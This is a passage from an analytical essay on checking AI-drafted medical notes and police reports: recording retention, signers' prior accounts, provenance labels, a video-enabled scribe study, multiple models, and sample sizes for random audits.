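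Liability also affects whether a hospital keeps recordings. A recording can show that a patient mentioned chest pain and the doctor ignored it, so the hospital's lawyers might prefer not to have it. But a recording could also protect a doctor whose patient wrongly claims that nobody warned her about a side effect. The hospital can't know in advance which kind of case it will face. Deleting every recording on a fixed schedule avoids the suspicion that it keeps only the helpful ones, but it also destroys recordings the hospital could use to find its own mistakes.

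There is a strong privacy argument against keeping every recording for years, but it is much weaker when only a few are kept for weeks. A hospital could select visits at random, have someone compare the signed notes with the recordings within the 30 days, and then delete the recordings as usual. It should select the visits after the clinicians have signed, because clinicians who knew which visits would be checked might review those drafts more carefully than the rest.

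This arrangement would measure how often notes are wrong, but it would not help an insurer or a patient who later questions a particular visit. To help them, the hospital would have to keep the recording until the dispute period ends, or perhaps let the patient decide.

### Writing before reading the draft

A signer can also write a short account before seeing the AI draft. This restores a separate observation, provided the signer made one.

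People are poor at correcting text that someone else has written. FAS describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better at work, but a department would be unwise to assume so.

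Requiring officers to edit AI drafts does not ensure that they correct errors. Axon's Draft One lets departments require changes to between 10 and 40 percent of a draft's words, but moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by rearranging a false paragraph. FAS suggests planting realistic errors and counting how many of them officers remove, which would at least measure the officers' attention. Draft One can insert deliberate errors, such as mentions of squirrels, but these are too unlike a model's usual mistakes to measure attention well.

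An account written before the officer opens the AI draft is useful even if she then reads the draft carelessly. Suppose Officer Cole had a clear view of the driver this time and writes three sentences before opening her draft. Short accounts leave things out, so suppose she would mention the driver reaching under the seat 60 percent of the time if it happened and 5 percent of the time if it did not. If she mentions it, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12. Officer Reed's report had already raised the prosecutor's confidence to 90 percent, and Cole's account raises it to 99 percent, compared with 92 percent when she signed the same sentence in an AI draft.

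If Cole leaves the movement out, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the prosecutor's confidence drops to 79 percent. If she had signed a draft instead, the prosecutor would not have seen this reason for doubt. If she writes that she was standing behind the car, the prosecutor knows not to count her as an eyewitness.

FAS notes that drafting reports directly from camera recordings leaves no opportunity to capture an officer's own experience before AI text influences it. Axon's Draft One now comes close to providing that opportunity with a box where officers add details before the software writes the draft. Axon tells officers to treat these details as an informal memo "for your eyes only" and does not keep them. Saving them with the time of writing would give courts an account that predates the draft. The box should also appear earlier, because the software currently reads the transcripts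 and suggests what officers might add before they fill it in.

Doctors could also write a short account of findings they did not say aloud, such as a soft abdomen. The main drawback is the time this takes. Clinicians at five US hospitals saved 16 minutes a day on documentation after adopting AI scribes, so a one-minute account for each of sixteen patients would take up all the time saved. It would make more sense to require an account only where a separate observation matters most, such as after a physical examination that supports a decision to operate, or after an officer uses force.

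The evidence for writing an account before seeing a draft is indirect. The Carnegie Mellon experiment shows that reviewers miss errors, but it doesn't show that a prior account helps them catch more. A trial could randomly assign officers to write before or after seeing a draft and compare both sets of reports with video. The prior accounts would have to stay in the file regardless of the result, because they can contradict a report even if they don't improve it.

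### Labels and links

Some record systems can already identify the source of every character, as the Oregon study of intensive care notes showed. With the sources displayed, readers could see which words the signer typed, which came from an older note and which a model generated. Labels would work best on single words, because when a clinician corrects only a dose, the typed number may be the only part of the sentence that came from outside the draft. A label on the whole note would hide that.

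Labels show who entered the words, but someone else may have made the observation. A doctor may type what a nurse told her. An officer may paste chatbot text into a report, and the software may label it as copied without showing what produced it. Labels therefore help auditors discount repetition more than they help them find witnesses. If labels show that six notes contain the same copied examination, an auditor can count it once, but still has to find out whether the first author examined the patient.

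Linking each sentence to the moment on the recording that supports it would help more with identifying who witnessed what. If Cole's report says the driver reached under the seat and the link plays Reed's shout, a lawyer can tell in a few seconds that the observation was Reed's. In a medical note, the same kind of link could show whether a statement came from a doctor's finding or a daughter's remark on the phone.

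Draft One offers a simpler version, which shows the recording and its transcript beside the draft. But Axon says the permission to view the recording is off by default for each new user role. An officer without that permission can still read the transcript and use Draft One. If the transcript has lost the "don't" from "I don't have a gun", checking the report against the transcript will seem to confirm the mistake.

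Like AI models that check notes, links from a note to the recording do little to reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. Software could list the parts of a recording that no sentence draws on, but most of the list would be small talk, and a busy reader might soon stop looking at it. A link also confirms only that somebody said the words, so if an interpreter mistranslates a patient, the linked audio will contain the same mistake.

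### A camera as a second channel

A camera can add information that neither labels nor links can recover from audio. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that used video from smart glasses. Ten pharmacists recorded 110 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The researchers used 10 recordings to refine the instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tested it on the other 100, first with video and sound and then with sound alone. Pharmacists prepared the correct answers.

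| Information | Correct with video and sound | Correct with sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine's strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Medicine's name | 98% | 80% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Patient's details | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for taking the medicine | 99% | 99% |
| All 2,160 items | 98% | 81% |

Most of the errors the camera prevented were omissions, which fell from 358 to 10. Incorrect entries fell from 52 to 36, which could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Strength and form accounted for 267 of the 410 errors with sound alone, because people often show a packet without reading out what is printed on it, and an audio scribe can't record those details from sound.

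The test conditions favoured video because every patient had the packets at hand, the labels were new, the lighting was mostly good, and the researchers had refined their instructions for video but not for sound alone. Real patients sometimes forget their medicines or bring a faded box. The results also varied between pharmacists, and for one of them the scribe got only 86 percent of strengths and forms right even with video.

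Video adds an observation, but one model still combines it with the audio into a single record. In the test, the model sometimes recorded 145 milligrams as 160. If a second clinician's glasses sent pictures to the same model, the model could easily misread the same label again. If a patient says one dose and the packet shows another, the model may resolve the conflict without mentioning it, though an auditor would want to know about it.

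The saved pictures are therefore at least as valuable as the better note. Menz and colleagues designed the scribe to supply images of the packets and a full transcript for checking, and for all ten omissions they could find the missing information there. An auditor can read a tablet's strength off a photograph without trusting the model. But the photograph can't show whether the patient takes the tablets, just as a video of a doctor pressing on an abdomen can't show what the doctor felt.

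Police body cameras already provide a second channel of evidence, video. Draft One does not use it, so a reviewer who watches the video sees evidence that the drafting model did not have. Filming in clinics would make the privacy problem worse, so a hospital might reasonably limit it to things such as medicine packets and wounds.

### Drafting with several models

A hospital could give its doctors one AI scribe and its nurses another. If the rough correlations from the staged visits held there, two notes from the same model would be worth about 1.3 independent notes, and two from different products would be worth between 1.4 and 1.7, a modest gain.

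The benefit of adding a second product could also disappear if that product is worse. Carnegie Mellon researchers tried three kinds of generative AI on police reports and found that error rates differed between products and between types of report, according to FAS. In one assault case, the input indicated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI report stated that the victim had refused to go. A department that adds a tool prone to such errors makes its reports less alike but also less accurate.

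Two models could instead draft the same record, with software showing the signer only where the drafts disagree. Checking those passages would be easier than searching a whole draft for mistakes. But as with a checking model, she would get no warning about errors that the two models share, and she might well trust the passages containing them more because both drafts agreed.

Nor would a second model add an observation, since both would work from the same audio.

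### Checking a random sample

To find an error that many records share, an auditor has to compare some of them with a source outside the text. Suppose a drafting model makes one particular mistake, such as turning a spoken "fifteen" into "fifty", in 2 percent of a hospital's notes. An auditor picks 150 notes at random and compares each with its recording. The chance that one random note does not have the error is 0.98, so the chance of finding at least one case is

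1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Comparing the 150 notes with each other might not reveal any dose errors. The notes describe different patients, who have no reason to be on the same dose, so a "fifty" in one does not contradict a "fifteen" in another.

Rarer errors need much larger samples. For an error in a share p of notes, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

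which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Share of notes with the error | Chance of finding a case in 150 notes | Notes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 26% | 1,497 |

If a reviewer needs half an hour for each note and its recording, 150 notes take 75 hours and 1,497 take almost 750. A hospital might pay for the smaller review every few months but would probably not pay for the larger one. Yet at a hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year, an error in 0.2 percent of them affects 200. An auditor who finds no case of the error in 150 notes can be fairly confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 2 percent, which could still be almost 2,000 notes a year.

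A single case also looks like an ordinary slip, so the auditor would probably need to see the same mistake twice before suspecting the model. The chance of seeing it twice in 150 notes is about 80 percent, and raising that to 95 percent takes 236 notes. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they notice only four in five, the chance of finding at least one case in 150 notes falls from 95 to 91 percent.

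Auditors can use a smaller sample if they target the notes where an error is more likely. Suppose the error affects 0.2 percent of all notes but occurs only when a patient takes a certain drug, and 5 percent of notes mention that drug. The error rate among those notes is 4 percent, so a random sample of 74 of them has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. The auditor has to suspect the drug first, perhaps because a pharmacist has queried a dose. A sensible audit combines a random sample of all notes, which can turn up errors nobody suspected, with smaller targeted samples.

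According to FAS, Boulder's police tried auditing AI-generated reports against video footage each month, while Oklahoma City's compared AI reports with officer-written ones. Boulder's method can find a mistake that appears in every AI report. Oklahoma City's can show that AI reports are longer or vaguer than officers' own, but it can't show which are accurate if the reports describe different incidents. A department that checked 20 reports a month would need eight months to check 150, and would have to start again if the vendor changed the model before then.

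Checking more recordings does not help an auditor find errors about things that nobody said aloud. If half of the cases of a 2 percent error are of this kind, the auditor can detect the error in only 1 percent of notes, and the chance of finding a case in a sample of 150 drops to 78 percent. If all of the cases are of this kind, the chance is zero for any sample size. For example, if a scribe leaves out every lump that a doctor feels but doesn't mention, each note will still match its recording. To find these omissions, the auditor would need scans, biopsy reports, or what the doctors wrote before they opened the drafts.
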